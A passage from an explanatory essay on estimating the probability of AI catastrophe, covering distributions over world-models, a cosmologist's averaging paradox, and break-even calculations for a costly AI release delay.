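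Robins's history supports the reader on this, because the Anthropic paper changed his mind about whether AI would share human goals by default without any catastrophe. The paper would have had much less effect on someone who had never expected AI to share them. So the argument gives a good reason to expect agreement to come slowly, and to state which framework an estimate assumes, but it doesn't show that evidence short of a catastrophe is useless.

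### Keeping the scenarios separate

Another response to deep uncertainty is to report a distribution over models of the world instead of a single number. Suppose Harriet gives a 5% chance to a model in which doom is almost certain, 70% to a model in which it has a 1% chance, and 25% to a model in which current AI is mostly hype and the danger is negligible. Her total is 5.7%, about 5 points of which come from the first model. If she reads that protections against engineered viruses are weaker than she thought, she can raise the 1% in the second model to 3% and leave the other two models alone. Her total becomes 7.1%. If she had kept only the 5.7%, she could not have worked out how much the news mattered.

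The blogger who recommends this approach also describes a case where it seems to go wrong. A journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation and that its makers will shut it down. He says he has no idea, but when pressed he gives a 1% chance that the probability lies between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, 1% that it lies between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a probability of 100%. The journalist averages these correctly and reports that a famous cosmologist sees a 0.43% (1 in 230) chance of shutdown. The cosmologist is appalled, because his median was 10⁻⁵⁰.

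About nine-tenths of the 0.43% comes from the top slice of the distribution, where the chance of shutdown is between 10% and 100%. If the blogger could permanently remove the danger with a device that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe, his own distribution would imply that he should use it, but he thinks that would be crazy.

Several readers blamed the cosmologist's distribution rather than the averaging. He had no reason to stop at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and if he had spread his belief evenly down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the average would have been a tenth as large. His answer therefore depended on a cut-off he had picked only because it sounded extreme. He probably didn't believe the 1% he gave to the top slice. One reader suggested that it would be more informative to headline the expert's 1% chance that we live in a world where the risk is high. That would encourage people to find out whether to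 take the 1% seriously before building any devices.

The same applies to AI. Averaging is still the right way to get a probability to bet on, but Harriet's 5.7% depends mostly on the 5% weight she gave to catastrophe being nearly certain. That 5% is the figure to question first, and readers can question it only if she publishes the distribution.

### When a precaution becomes worth its cost

An estimate affects a decision only if it falls on a different side of some threshold from the alternative estimates. Suppose a government could make companies wait a year before releasing more capable AI, at a cost of $800 billion. If doom would kill all 8 billion people alive, and the government would pay $1 million to prevent one death, the loss would be $8 quadrillion. This figure leaves out future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about including them because an almost unlimited loss would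 justify nearly any sacrifice, however small the probability.

The delay is worth its cost if P(doom) exceeds:

break-even probability = cost / (loss × share of the risk that the delay removes)

If the delay removed 1% of the risk, for example by lowering it from 17% to 16.83%, the break-even probability would be 1%. The table shows results for several shares of risk removed and three of Robins's figures, which are 3% (his 2025 headline), 5% (his gut feeling after the debate with Shapira) and 17% (his August 2026 estimate).

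| Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability | At 3% | At 5% | At 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 1% | 1% | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 0.25% | 4% | Don't delay | Delay | Delay |
| 0.1% | 10% | Don't delay | Don't delay | Delay |
| 0.05% | 20% | Don't delay | Don't delay | Don't delay |

Using 3% rather than 17% changes the decision only if the delay would remove between about 0.06% and 0.33% of the risk. With these costs, anyone who thinks a delay would remove even 1% of the risk should support it at all three estimates. Shapira said he saw little value in arguing over whether someone's P(doom) should be 20% or 60%, and he would be right for most rows of this table.

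The share of the risk that a delay removes deserves at least as much argument as P(doom). It could be negative, since a delay might let a less careful rival take the lead. Someone who gives the delay a 55% chance of removing 1% of the risk and a 45% chance of adding 1% expects it to remove only 0.1%. Their break-even P(doom) is 10%, so 17% is high enough to justify the delay and 5% is not. If they thought the delay was more likely to add risk than to remove it, a higher P(doom) would make them oppose it more strongly.

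A published P(doom) usually doesn't contain the estimate this calculation needs. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to explain why. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect them. Similarly, if a forecaster expects governments to delay dangerous AI, their estimate already includes the benefit of the delay. A government deciding whether to delay needs two probabilities of doom, one with the delay and one without it. The reader doubted that anyone could define the second for AI, because making a system do what its users want is both a safety measure and part of making a good product.

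Many precautions cost far less than $800 billion. Robins told Shapira that he would support largely the same policies at 1%, 5% or 15%, and many of them even at 80%. His list included public funding for safety research, shared computing resources for researchers, better cybersecurity at AI companies and skilled immigration. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise choosing policies that suit a range of estimates, although they and Robins disagree about whether the estimates mean anything. Robins called such policies "Pareto optimal", meaning that they leave nobody worse off. That is too strong, because taxpayers have to fund the research and his list also included competing with China, which many people who worry about AI consider dangerous. But a cheap and effective precaution has such a low break-even probability that the arguments over Robins's discount hardly affect whether it is worthwhile.

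When a precaution is expensive and has a small effect, the scenarios behind P(doom) can matter as much as P(doom) itself. Suppose the delay removes 0.1% of the risk, and two officials both put P(doom) at 17%. One thinks the risk is 17% however the unknown facts turn out. The other sees a 25% chance of a world where it is 65% and a 75% chance of one where it is 1%. Both should support the delay if they have to decide today. But in the safer world, the delay would cost $800 billion and bring only $80 billion in benefits. If research could reveal in time which world they are in, the second official should be willing to pay up to $540 billion for it, the value of a 75% chance of avoiding a $720 billion net loss. The first official should pay nothing. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates thought the best early way to tell low-risk from high-risk worlds was to estimate the probability that alignment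 is easy, a question he considered badly under-researched.
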